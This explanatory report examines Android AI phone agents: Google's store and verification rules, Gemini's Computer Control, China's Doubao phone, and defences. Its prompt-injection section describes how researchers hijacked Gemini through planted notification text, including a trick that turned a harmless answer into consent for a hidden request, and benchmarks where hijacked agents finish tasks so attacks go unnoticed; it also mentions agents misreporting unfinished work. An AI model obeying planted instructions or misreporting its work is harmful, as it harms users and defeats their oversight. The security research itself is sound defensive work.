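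If Google instead let users declare that they need an autonomous assistant, criminals would tell their victims to make that declaration, just as they now tell them to turn on the accessibility service. Disabled users have a strong interest in preventing this. People who depend on a screen reader cannot protect themselves by leaving the service off, and a fake screen reader with the label would see everything the real one sees. Strict review of the label protects these users, even though its narrow definition excludes some tools they want.

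Google acknowledges in its user guidance that a legitimate app for people with disabilities may ask the user to allow restricted settings. To do so, the user has to find a small menu several screens deep, possibly without the app that would help them operate the phone. Some will need another person to do it. Under Advanced Protection, a disabled person who relies on an automation tool has to choose between that tool and Android's strongest security setting.

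Automation developers face the problem that their products can depend on permission that Google later narrows. The Play Store still allows automation that follows fixed rules, but developers have had to adapt to new conditions several times since 2017. heise online's *Android 17* cites Bitwarden, a password manager, as a legitimate app that uses the accessibility service to find form fields.

Requiring such apps to move to narrower functions is good security practice, provided those functions exist and work on people's phones. When Google issued its ultimatum in 2017, almost nobody's phone had the replacement. The timing for AI agents was similar. In February 2026, a month after the ban took effect, Google (2026) said its structured app actions for assistants such as Gemini were in early beta.

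### Apps from outside the store

The ban on autonomous agents does not apply to sideloaded ones. An agent downloaded from a website would work once the user lifted the restricted settings. In 2017, reyammer warned about this outcome.

Google's newest measure, developer verification, does apply to these apps. Under the programme, which Google (2025) announced in August, developers must prove their identity to Google and register their apps, wherever they distribute them. Otherwise, users cannot install the apps in the normal way on certified Android devices, the phones and tablets that Google approves to carry its own apps. Google's *Android developer verification* says that the programme deters bad actors and makes it harder for them to cause harm repeatedly. A criminal whom Google has caught would need another identity to return under a new name.

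The programme is only partly in force. Google originally planned to require, from September 2026, that every app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand come from a verified developer. When the rules took effect there on 30 September, they covered only Google Play and six other participating stores, including those of Samsung and Xiaomi. Most of the trojans in the previous section came from websites, which this phase leaves out.

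*Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 and will extend to all install sources over several months. Google says the apps already registered account for more than 99% of Android installations. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification.

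People will still be able to install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow. Simons (2026) lists the steps in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. The user finds the option in the hidden developer settings, turns it on, unlocks the phone again and confirms that nobody is pressuring them. They then restart the phone, wait 24 hours, and return to allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

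Google says the delay is aimed at scammers who keep a victim on the phone and coach them past each warning before they can think or ask for help. A day's wait should disrupt such a call. It will probably do less against a fake streaming app, because the user wants the app and can install it the next day. Someone who has chosen "indefinitely" will not face the wait again.

Verification also shows only who registered an app. A verified developer can publish an autonomous agent on a website without breaking the store's rule, and a criminal with a borrowed or stolen identity may be able to register a trojan. Google can act against that identity afterwards, but this protects later users more than the trojan's first victims.

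### The objection to Google as the verifier

The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for software that anyone may use, study, share and change, objects to giving Google this role. Lasota, Palepu and Presutti (2026), who all work for the foundation, explain why in *Google Android Antitrust Ruling Shows the Next Battle*. They accept that fraud and malware are real problems, and that developers will still be able to distribute apps outside Google Play. But they argue that independent distribution will depend on Google's terms, with warnings and delays for anyone who refuses them. Other stores and open-source repositories check software in their own ways, and those checks would become subordinate to Google's.

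They compare Google's position with earlier claims by dominant companies. The Bell telephone system argued that other companies' devices would endanger its network, but in 1968 the American regulator rejected a blanket ban and allowed devices that did no harm. The comparison supports the foundation's view that a real security concern does not necessarily justify control by the dominant company. It fits developer verification less closely, because Google is not imposing a blanket ban.

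The foundation also asked the European Commission, during its consultation on access to Android, that no developer should need a Google account or any agreement with Google to use Android's interoperability features, which let outside software work with the system. Neowin's *Free Software Foundation Europe pushes EU to force Google* reports the foundation's concern that some developers could face surveillance or retaliation if they had to register their identity with a private company. The hobbyist accounts help only developers whose apps are installed on 50 devices or fewer.

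The campaign Keep Android Open goes further and says that Google will block every unregistered app with "no opt-out", which is wrong as long as the advanced flow exists. The foundation's narrower objection is harder to dismiss, because Google sets the terms of registration, writes the store rule that keeps rival agents from using the accessibility service, and makes its own agent.

Lasota and colleagues want developers, users, civil society and regulators to share in governing such systems. They do not explain who would check an app downloaded from a website instead of an app store, which is how many banking trojans reach their victims. An independent body could verify developers' identities without competing against them, but like Google, it could not tell from a developer's name what an app will do once it can read and press everything on the screen.

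## Gemini's screen automation and the access Google reserves for itself

On 25 February 2026, four weeks after Google Play's ban on autonomous agents took effect, Google announced that its own agent, Gemini, would order food, buy groceries and book rides inside other companies' apps (McCullough, 2026). Gemini does this through Computer Control, the part of Android that runs apps in a separate virtual window. Assistants that users download cannot get the permission needed to use it.

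### How Computer Control works

In May 2025 Google demonstrated a prototype agent that found a document online, scrolled through it and then searched YouTube for related videos. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) explains that the prototype recorded the screen with Android's screen-capture function and used the accessibility service to tap and swipe. Google played parts of the demonstration video at double speed. The agent took over the whole phone while it worked, so an alarm or an incoming call could disrupt it.

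Computer Control avoids this by giving the agent its own virtual display, touchscreen and keyboard. The assistant asks Android for a session, naming up to six apps it will operate, and the agent starts once the user agrees. utzcoz (2026), a developer who analysed Android's source code in March, found that Android waits two seconds after a tap, and three after opening an app, before it signals that the screen has settled. These pauses could take up 40 seconds of an order that needs 20 taps, which matters less when the user is doing something else.

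Computer Control is also much narrower than the accessibility service. The code that utzcoz examined includes a strict mode in which the assistant can open only the apps it named. Android always blocks the component that shows permission prompts, so an assistant cannot press "Allow" for itself as the Klopatra trojan did. The consent screens ignore taps made through an overlay, a method used in the *Cloak and Dagger* experiment. A session cannot start on a locked phone, and it closes if the assistant crashes. The code allowed five sessions at once, though Google's developer guide gives a limit of one.

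### Supported apps and phones

The feature, still a beta, reached Samsung's Galaxy S26 in March with six apps: Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks. By July it worked with more than 40, according to *3 Google updates from Galaxy Unpacked 2026* (Shroff, 2026). On 10 November, Google extended it from the United States and South Korea to the United Kingdom, India and Japan. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users there must be at least 18 and own a recent high-end phone, such as a Pixel 10, Pixel 11 or Galaxy S26. When the feature came to the Pixel 10, free users got about five requests a day and subscribers to Google's Ultra plan got up to 120, according to Android Central's *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks*.

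Google has named only some of the supported apps. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes the full list, which Google sends to phones from its servers. On 12 November the list held 114 apps for phones with the current stable version of Android 17, eight more than two days earlier. Another 20 appeared only in an early test version. Each entry pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, so a counterfeit of the Uber app would not qualify. Microsoft Word and Outlook were on the list, but Gemini could not yet operate them directly.

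Gemini's screen automation works only with apps on Google's list. In India, it can order through Zomato and Blinkit but not through their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. Google's choice of apps could therefore affect competition between delivery companies as well as between assistants. Siddiqui quotes Google's documentation as applying the limit to Computer Control itself, so another company's assistant would probably be restricted to the same list.

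### When the user has to step in

Siddiqui tested the feature by asking Gemini to order from a nearby restaurant through Zomato. The app opened on a screen about dark mode. Gemini got past it, searched for the restaurant, picked the dish in the right portion size, and added it to the basket along with a free dessert. It then stopped and left the payment to the user.

According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini may hand control to the user when a task requires entering a password or payment details, signing in, creating an account or completing a transaction. For some smaller steps, such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address, it aims to ask for confirmation and then continue by itself. The user can also open a live view at any time and press "Take control", or end the task by pressing "Stop task" in the notification.

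Google cautiously writes on the help page that Gemini "may" pause and "aims to" ask. It lists possible mistakes, including buying something without permission, ordering the wrong quantity and reporting an unfinished task as finished. Google advises against using the feature for emergencies or tasks involving sensitive information, and calls monitoring the most important protection. But the main attraction of a background agent is that the user can stop watching. In the announcement, Shroff invites people to use other apps or close the phone while Gemini works, but tells them in a footnote to "supervise closely".

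Android does not appear to enforce the pause before payment. Google's guide says that an assistant can hand control to the user, for example to confirm a transaction, but whether it does depends on its developer. A careless company's assistant could have the same permission, operate within the same virtual window and press "Pay" without asking the user.

### Who can hold the permission

Google describes the ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission as privileged and limits the framework to assistants that the device maker has preinstalled. In the source code, utzcoz found that the permission's protection level is "internal|knownSigner", so Android checks the assistant's signing certificate against a list of approved ones. Users can refuse an approved assistant but cannot approve any others.

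Samsung or Motorola could preinstall a different assistant that uses Computer Control, because Google's documentation does not reserve the permission for Gemini by name. Android Authority inferred from the code that access would go to apps trusted by Google or the phone's manufacturer. In practice, it has gone to Google. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* reported that when the setting appeared in a test version of Android 16, the only app listed was the Google app, which runs Gemini. The European Commission also describes Computer Control as currently reserved for Google's services. In August 2026, five months after Gemini began using Computer Control, Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* still called it an "upcoming" interface.

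### Two ways to add milk and eggs

A user who asks Gemini to add milk and eggs to a grocery basket could get the same result through AppFunctions, Android's system for structured app actions. The supermarket's developer would have to write a function that takes a list of products and returns the updated basket, and describe the function and its inputs in plain language. Android indexes the description, and the AI model uses it to decide when to call the function. Gemini looks up the function and fills in "milk" and "eggs", and the supermarket's code adds them to the basket.

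That code has to handle requests that tapping a button would never produce. A shopper in the app picks one carton from a row of pictures, but the function receives only the word "milk" and must choose a product or return an error. Google advises developers to test how their functions handle missing values and inputs written by a model. To reach Gemini's users, the developer must also join a preview programme and submit the app through Google's console. Only named testers can use the connected app until it is published.

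Screen automation requires no work from the supermarket, which McCullough presents as an advantage, calling it "agentic reach with zero code". But it is less precise and less private than using a function. Gemini receives pictures of every screen it passes through, which may show a home address or past orders, whereas a function returns only what the developer chose to include. A redesigned page or an unexpected pop-up can also lead Gemini to press the wrong thing. With a function, the more likely mistakes are a badly matched product or a call to the wrong function because of a misleading description. Either method could expose the model to malicious text, in a product review on the screen or in the data that a function returns.

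Screen automation is easier to watch than a function call, because the live view shows each tap, while a function runs out of sight. In the March source code, Android recorded which assistant called which app and when, and kept the record for seven days, according to utzcoz. Version 37.2 of Android's programming interface added a control that lets users decide when an assistant may call an app's functions, according to *AppFunctionManager*, Google's reference page for programmers. For apps whose developers have not adopted the control, Android defaults to "always allow", and the user has to find the setting to change that.

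Google tells developers that they are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, but with Computer Control the preinstalled assistant is in control. Google's guide to Computer Control mentions no way for an app to refuse it, though there may be an indirect one. As of June 2026, Google's help page said that screen automation does not work on apps available as Connected Apps, which include published functions. A supermarket that doesn't want Gemini operating its app could therefore offer functions instead, but it would have to register them with Google.

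Neither method is open to a downloaded assistant, because calling another app's functions also requires a reserved permission, EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS.

### Supervision tools, finished and unfinished

Google has shipped the live view, the buttons to stop or take over, and the setting that allows or blocks screen automation. It has also been building controls for agents more generally, which were less complete when reporters found them.

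In August 2026 a test version of Android 17's second quarterly update included an "Agents" page among its privacy controls. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*, found the page empty. Its description referred to agents that can "access info or take actions within apps", which suggests that it would cover other companies' agents as well as Google's. The page could help someone notice an agent they had forgotten about, but a list of installed agents would not show what each one had done. Google has promised an expanded privacy dashboard that records AI activity, and a status-bar symbol called Android Halo that appears while an agent works in the background. Neither had been released by the end of August. The finished update began rolling out on 10 November, according to HelenTech's *Google、Gemini Intelligence のタスク自動化を日本にも展開へ*, but features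 seen in a beta are sometimes dropped before release.

A permission that may let trusted apps control what is on the screen of a locked phone was also unfinished when Vargas (2026) reported on it in July, in *Android’s most powerful app permission*. Google was preparing a clearer warning for it. The code that Android Authority examined in 2025 already included a way for an assistant to ask for its virtual display to stay unlocked after the phone locked, provided the user had unlocked the phone to start the session.

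Letting an agent work while the phone is locked would be useful for a slow task such as comparing hotels, since the owner could put the phone away. A thief who picked up the phone would still face the lock screen. But the owner would be unlikely to notice a mistake or a hijacked agent. Klopatra's operators preferred to work at night behind a black display for the same reason. A warning shown when the owner grants the permission does little to reduce this risk, so it would be more effective to make payments and messages wait until the owner unlocks the phone.

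### What ChatGPT can do on the same phone

Android users can already replace Gemini with OpenAI's ChatGPT as the default assistant, but this gives ChatGPT little power over the phone. It can hold a spoken conversation or answer in text, according to *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini's job on Android* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026). It cannot open a supermarket's app and fill a basket.

OpenAI seems to be working on more. In a ChatGPT version from November 2026, Mehta and AssembleDebug found text for features that OpenAI had not released and may never release. The features would let ChatGPT, with the user's permission, look up contacts, read the call history, place calls, and read and send text messages. ChatGPT could also read the current screen to answer a question about it, and pause or skip music through Android's notification access, but not open a music app or choose something new to play.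 Judging by one setting, users might be able to summon Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, while the phone is locked.

None of the published text describes tapping or typing inside another app. Even if OpenAI released every feature it describes, ChatGPT could read a shopping list from the screen and text it to a relative, but could not place the order as Gemini can. OpenAI could build an agent that uses the accessibility service, but would have to distribute it outside Google Play.

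### Vetting and competition

The security argument for this arrangement is that Google and device makers can vet a small number of deeply integrated assistants, and that users know whom to blame if one goes wrong. A criminal also cannot use a fake streaming app to install a preinstalled assistant on someone's phone. Google also presents the restrictions as an early stage. McCullough wrote that the company was starting with a few apps and phones to get feedback, and hoped to reach more developers and manufacturers with Android 17.

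The European Commission argues that rivals cannot offer an equally capable assistant without equally deep access to Android, and that Google keeps many of the key features almost exclusively for Gemini. Google also writes its app store's rule on agents and sends phones the list of apps that agents may operate. It could therefore delay competitors through decisions that each look reasonable on security grounds.

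Android can enforce some of the protections no matter who made the assistant. It can confine a session to the named apps, keep the agent away from permission prompts and ask the user for consent, and it could do the same with ChatGPT. That weakens the case for reserving Computer Control for Gemini. The pause before payment and resistance to malicious instructions depend on the assistant's developer, which supports the case for vetting. Someone should test both before any assistant, including Gemini, gets this permission.

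Preinstallation is a poor substitute for such a test. A device maker may choose an assistant because its developer pays for the position, and Google's guide to Computer Control sets out no safety standard for preinstalled assistants. The claim that Google answers for Gemini's safety is also only partly right. Google would suffer if Gemini emptied users' accounts, but its help page makes users responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

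## How trusted phone agents can be hijacked

Checking who made an assistant can keep criminals from getting privileged access, but attackers can still use prompt injection to hijack an honest company's agent. The agent reads text that strangers wrote, such as product reviews, emails and advertisements. The AI model receives this text together with the user's request and cannot reliably tell which instructions come from the user. Google warns users of Gemini's screen automation that a malicious instruction could make it place an order without confirmation, change a delivery address or send messages through an app's chat.

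### The attack on Gemini through notifications

Researchers have hijacked Gemini at least twice. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, did it with instructions planted in calendar invitations. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, then lowered the ratings to between very low and medium after Google added defences. Yair, who works at the security company SafeBreach, then looked for a way around those defences, and SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes the hijack that resulted.

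Gemini on Android can read a user's notifications aloud, which is useful while driving. The notifications include text from anyone who can message the phone by WhatsApp, Slack or SMS. Yair hid instructions in such messages, and Gemini processed them when the user asked to hear the notifications. The attack did not require a malicious app on the phone.

The hidden text could change Gemini's responses. In one demonstration, Gemini attributed a fake message to a real contact. It took the name from other notifications, so an attacker would not need to know whom the victim trusts. Hidden text could also make Gemini control lights, a boiler or windows in a connected home, open web pages, or start a Zoom call that streamed video from the phone. Yair also got Gemini to store false information in its long-term memory and to schedule a daily reading of the user's recent messages. Gemini's memory belongs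 to the user's Google account, so the false information could carry over to the user's tablet or smart speaker.

After the calendar research, Google stopped hidden text from triggering an unrelated tool, either immediately or when the user later said something harmless such as "thanks". Gemini refused every time Yair tried the delayed method, but it would still act if it had asked for permission and the user had said yes. Yair therefore made Gemini ask a harmless question alongside a request for permission that the user could not hear or understand. When the user answered the harmless question, Gemini treated the answer as consent to the hidden request.

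Yair reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, a filter for malicious text, had stopped the attack. Google made the change on its own servers, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the technique outside research.

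SafeBreach does not report how often the finished attack worked. Its demonstrations involved Gemini's voice assistant and its connected tools, and Google launched screen automation three months after the fix, so the research does not show whether an attacker could hijack a grocery order that Gemini is placing in the background. It does show how quickly a safety rating can go out of date. Nassi and colleagues had rated the remaining risk medium or below, and one of them reported a way past the defences in the same month they published.

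### Experiments on agents that operate the screen

In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models 142 everyday tasks in 13 apps on emulated Android phones. They planted instructions in messages, web pages, social posts, stored files and results from connected tools. A program checked the state of the phone, for example whether an email had gone to the attacker's address, and an AI model judged the unclear cases. The models, which include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were released from September 2025 to around the turn of the year, so all six are now well behind the best models.

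Gemini 3 Pro did worst, with an attack success rate of 66.9%. It reached the planted text in 130 runs, and followed the attacker's instruction fully in 76 of them and partly in 11. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 47.5%. MAI-UI-8B, a small model built for operating screens, had the lowest rate at 40.4%, but the rate excludes the 53 of 142 tasks in which it failed to reach the planted text. The remaining tasks were probably easier, so the lower figure is weak evidence that the small model is safer.

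Chen and colleagues did not test notifications or pop-ups. *GhostEI-Bench* (2025) tested both in 110 scenarios and found agents highly vulnerable to them. In *Not an A11y* (2026), Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues tried similar attacks on real phones with newer models. They used two agent programs, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, which read the screen mainly through Android's accessibility data. They ran each program with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B, two freely downloadable models from earlier in 2026.

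In most of these tests, the planted text told the agent to leave its task, open Android's settings and report the phone's build number, a harmless stand-in for private information. In one case, the user asked for a summary of a grocery list, and one item on the list was to look up the build number.

| Where the researchers planted the text | MobileRun, Gemma 4 | MobileRun, Qwen3.6 | Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 | Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6 |
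|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Pop-up over the app in use | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Accessibility data invisible to the user | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Grocery list | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

Attacks on invisible accessibility data are the hardest for a user to catch, because nothing on the screen would look wrong. Giving MobileRun screenshots as well as accessibility data made attacks less successful in some configurations but not others.

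The zeros in the last column are weak evidence of safety because each Mobile-Use figure rests on only five trials. An agent that fell for an attack 45% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of resisting it in all five. Both models are also much smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants, so the percentages may not apply to Gemini or ChatGPT.

All these experiments used text that the researchers had written in advance. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the attacker keeps adjusting it. The study used 83 attack cases in 12 apps, with either malicious text or fake dialog boxes. One of the three agents tested ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026 that Google has since followed with Gemini 4. Another ran on GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which is small enough to run on a phone.

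Ready-made attack texts from earlier studies succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6.8% of cases. The researchers then used software that watched the agent work, picked a moment when it was about to make an important decision, and rewrote the planted text after each failure. This succeeded in 85.1% of cases, with at most 15 attempts per case. For the small model, the rate rose from 34.5% to the same 85.1%.

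The 85% figure doesn't measure a criminal's chance of succeeding against a particular user, because the software knew exactly what the user had asked for and could see everything the agent did. A criminal would have to guess the task, but requests to order groceries or summarise messages are easy to guess, and the criminal could practise against the same agent on their own phone.

Many of the successful attacks would also have been hard to notice afterwards. Jin and colleagues looked at attacks that stole data or added an unwanted action, in tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro could normally complete. In 68% of these attacks, the agent also finished the user's task, so someone who checked only that the groceries were in the basket would have seen nothing wrong.

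### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its instructions by accident. Google warns of unauthorised purchases, for example, but gives no figures for how often they happen.

Jin and colleagues' tests give some idea of general reliability. With no attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 54.6% of the tasks, which were long and came from a collection that averages about 28 steps per task. An agent that fails may just stop partway, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often an agent does something its user never asked for. None of these studies measured that in a consumer assistant.

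Filters that look for malicious text cannot prevent such accidents. Limits on what the agent can do would help against both accidents and attacks.

### Defences and who can apply them

The model's developer can train it to ignore planted instructions, tell it to distrust what it reads, or filter the text first. Chen and colleagues tried two defences on Qwen3.5, one of the six models they studied. The first was a prompt telling the model to treat content from apps as untrusted. The second combined a similar prompt with a scanner for suspicious text and a check before risky actions.

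| Defence | Runs that reached the planted text | Agent followed the attacker, fully or partly | Agent resisted and finished the task | Agent resisted but did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 64 | 58 | 2 |
| Warning prompt | 127 | 47 | 60 | 20 |
| Prompt, scanner and action check | 126 | 45 | 57 | 24 |

The warning prompt reduced successful attacks mostly by making the agent give up. The extra layers added little. The scanner was good at catching blatant commands, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, but much of the planted text looked like an ordinary part of the app.

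Training may do more. Qwen3.6 followed far fewer planted instructions than Gemma 4 in most of Deivasigamani and colleagues' tests, although the two models differ in more than their training. A developer can also update a filter for every user at once, as Google did after Yair's report. But users depend on the developer to do this, and a less careful company might take longer or never do it.

The operating system can limit the damage even when the model has been fooled. If Android let an agent open only the notes app, the planted grocery list could not send it to the settings for the build number. Computer Control's strict mode restricts agents to named apps. But it would not stop a hijacked agent from changing the delivery address in the supermarket's app, because the agent needs that app to place the order.

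A confirmation screen can catch such changes if the operating system displays it. Yair's attack worked because Gemini checked for consent in a conversation that the attacker had influenced. A screen drawn by Android that shows the new address and ignores the agent's taps would be much harder to fake. To limit approval fatigue, Android should save these screens for actions that are hard to undo.

Android can also block the agent from sensitive screens, but the user must then do the steps on those screens. Android's logs are less useful for prevention. A record that Gemini opened the supermarket's app at six o'clock looks the same whether the agent was following the user's instructions or an attacker's. A reader could tell the difference only if the log showed where the agent got the address.

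Ahn and Lee (2026), in *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, built a version of Android that keeps part of this record by noting which apps an agent has recently read. It stopped the agent from sending messages if one of those apps was untrusted. In the test runs, this blocked every harmful message the agent tried to send. It also blocked harmless messages that the agent sent after reading untrusted content, and the untrusted marking carried over into a later task that involved no such content. An assistant with this restriction would not be very useful if it could not send anything after reading a web page.

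More precise tracking would require information that Android doesn't currently pass on. Ahn and Lee found that when an app displays a web page, the accessibility data they examined identifies the app but not the website the text came from. An advertisement inside a trusted news app therefore looks as trustworthy as the news. They also point out that the user must have authorised the action, even when the source is trusted. Otherwise, an agent could copy a genuine invoice from the user's own email and send it to a stranger.

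An official interface gives Android a place to enforce such limits. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied five open-source agents that had no official interface and relied on channels meant for debugging or accessibility, which added weaknesses of their own. Some of the agents used models as old as GPT-4V, from 2023, but a better model would not secure the connection between the agent and the phone. These weaknesses are an argument for giving outside developers a route like Computer Control instead of leaving them to improvise.

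An app that an agent operates can protect its most important actions. Banks already look for suspicious accessibility services, but detecting an agent does not show whether someone has hijacked it. Ahn and Lee note that with structured app actions, Android can authenticate the assistant making a request without establishing whose words led to it. A bank could instead ask the customer to approve each new payee by fingerprint on a screen showing the payee's name and the amount. A supermarket could do the same for a new delivery address.

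App developers can also reduce the amount of hostile text that an agent reads. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested 1,111 samples of malicious text in ordinary user posts. The choice of app affected the attacks' success rate more than the choice of model. Attacks worked at least 30% of the time in Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, which show many posts or listings by other people. They worked less often in WhatsApp and Spotify.

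A supermarket could therefore offer a structured action that returns product names and prices but no customer reviews. Chen and colleagues found that planted instructions worked least often when they arrived in a connected tool's results, which gives this approach some support. However, those tools used a different system from Android's AppFunctions, and a product name can also contain malicious text.

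### What a test before release could certify

A certifier could check the limits that ordinary software enforces. If Android prevents an agent from opening an app outside its list or pressing "Allow" on a permission prompt, testers can read the code, try to break the restriction and expect the same result each time. They could do the same for a payment screen that only the user can confirm. These results would hold even if an attacker fully controlled the model's decisions.

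The model itself is much harder to certify. Testers could report how often a particular version resisted a particular set of attacks. But even if an agent resisted all of 83 separate attacks, ordinary statistics would allow a true failure rate of about 3.5% on attacks of that kind, and even rare failures would happen often in an agent that millions of people use every day. The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but real attackers look for different ones.

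Jin and colleagues' results show that a fixed test can mislead. A certifier who used only the ready-made texts would have concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted about 93% of attacks. Some agents would also have passed without encountering the attack. When a human expert chose in advance where to plant the text, Gemini 3.1 Pro never reached it in 13.3% of tasks, and the small model never reached it in 22.9%. A useful test would have to follow each agent's actual route, adapt the attacks to it, and separately count the runs that never reached the planted text.

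Even a good test applies only to the version tested. Developers can change a model or a filter on their own servers without changing the app on the phone, which is how Google repaired Gemini. An update could reopen an old weakness in the same way. Jin and colleagues recommend retesting agents as developers update them. A certificate could require retesting, a deadline for fixing reported attacks, and a way to switch the agent off.

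Google makes a related argument about the certification that the European Union has ordered. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), a vice president and a director in Google's Android security team, write that standards for securing AI agents are still at an early stage. They want Google and device makers to keep the power to approve, suspend and revoke agents, arguing that those companies have the information needed to spot new threats. The research supports their view that someone must be able to act against an agent after it has passed its test.

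That doesn't mean Google should be the one to do so. Google took almost three months after Yair's report to confirm that it had fixed the problem. If the danger had been serious enough to justify a suspension during that time, Google would have had to suspend its own assistant, Gemini.

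## The Doubao phone and the apps that refused it

Google's power over phone agents comes largely from its app store and the services it supplies to phone manufacturers. China blocks Google, so the Chinese manufacturer ZTE and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, did not need its approval to put an agent on a phone. On 1 December 2025, almost three months before Google announced Gemini's screen automation, ZTE released a phone with ByteDance's agent, Doubao, built in. Doubao could operate other companies' apps without their developers' consent. Within days, some of China's most popular apps were blocking normal use on the phone.

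### A permission that ZTE could grant alone

The phone, the Nubia M153, was a prototype for developers and people in the industry. It cost 3,499 yuan, or $495, according to Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*. An owner could ask aloud for the best price on a product, and Doubao would open one shopping app after another, compare the offers and place an order. The phone sold out, and resellers asked as much as 12,999 yuan, according to 严 (2026) in *二代豆包手机有何变化？*.

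Doubao used INJECT_EVENTS, the system permission for input injection, to tap the screen. Ma (2025) explains in *What If ByteDance’s Doubao AI Smartphone Belonged to Tencent?* that ZTE signed Doubao with its own private key, which made the assistant part of the operating system and allowed it to hold the permission. Owners logged in to the phone with a Doubao account instead of a ZTE one, according to the newspaper article *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河”* (2025). Qi Yingnan, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told the newspaper that ZTE had in effect customised an operating system for Doubao.

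Google had little opportunity to object. Sacks (2026) explains in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that manufacturers in China build on the open-source version of Android and add their own app stores and services. ZTE therefore had no Google Play review to pass. A review might not have changed much, because Google Play's ban on autonomous agents covers apps that use the accessibility service, and Doubao had a more powerful alternative to that service. Sacks adds that no rule stops other manufacturers from granting permissions like INJECT_EVENTS to AI agents.

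INJECT_EVENTS lets Doubao press the screen but not read it, although both Sacks and the experts whom Li and colleagues consulted describe the permission as allowing both. Doubao must have read the screen through some other access, which ZTE was equally free to provide.

### What the owner approved

On 3 December the Doubao team defended the design, saying that the assistant involved no hacking and used INJECT_EVENTS only with the user's explicit consent. The user had to start the simulated taps and could interrupt them, according to the news summaries in DoNews' *豆包手机助手*. Doubao would not make payments or pass identity checks on the user's behalf. ByteDance said that it did not store screen content in the cloud or use it to train models.

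ZTE had already built the permission into the phone. The owner could decide whether to use the assistant, but had to rely on ByteDance to ask first and to stop at the payment page. Gemini's users rely on Google in much the same way.

Owners may also not have realised how much they were sharing. According to an industry expert cited by Sacks, when a task needed planning, the phone uploaded a picture of the screen at each step, and ByteDance's servers processed it without storing it. An owner who asked Doubao to order groceries would therefore send ByteDance pictures of the pages showing the delivery address.

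In one viral video, a user found their bank balance visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. The assistant might have written the balance into a chat that synced across devices, so the video does not prove that ByteDance stored screenshots. Still, someone who approves an agent on one phone would be unlikely to expect their bank balance to appear elsewhere.

The phone's owner also could not consent for the other people whose information was on the screen. A WeChat conversation includes messages from friends and colleagues, who had not agreed to let ByteDance process them.

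### The first week

The day after the launch, users reported that WeChat stopped working when Doubao tried to operate it. Tencent's WeChat is China's main messaging app, and people also use it for payments, bookings and shopping. It displayed a message about an abnormal login environment and forced users out. It also briefly froze some accounts, according to DoNews' *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (2026). Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers in their apps to turn off the assistant before continuing.

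Alibaba's apps went further. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reports that the shopping app Taobao and several others blocked logins even when the owner opened them by hand. Alibaba's payment app, Alipay, also blocked the phone, according to Sacks. The game Honor of Kings could detect Doubao's attempts to control it, though people could still start it themselves.

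WeChat denied deliberately acting against Doubao and suggested that the assistant had triggered the app's existing security controls. This is plausible, because large apps automatically look for signs of fraud, and simulated taps are a reasonable sign to look for. WeChat's explanation for that week became less important in October 2026, when WeChat appeared on a list of apps whose developers had expressly refused Doubao.

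On 5 December, ByteDance limited Doubao's use for farming points, in financial apps and in some games, and said it wanted to work out rules with app developers. Wallstreetcn's *Doubao seizes the entrance, poked the hornet's nest* (2025) called this "a step back". Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, said in comments published by the university that it was surprising how quickly the dispute became a full blockade.

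The blocks also hurt the phone's value. Resale prices fell to between 2,000 and 3,000 yuan, below the original price, according to 虎嗅网's *豆包二代手机幕后* (2026). The blocks may not explain the whole drop, since prices of scarce gadgets often fall once the excitement fades. But the app developers had shown that they could make system-level access much less useful even though they couldn't revoke it.

### Fraud, advertising and rivalry

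Banks had the clearest security argument. Sacks reports that they could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's, the same problem they have with trojans such as Klopatra. If a bank accepted injected taps because some came from Doubao, it would lose one of its few warnings that someone else was operating the phone.

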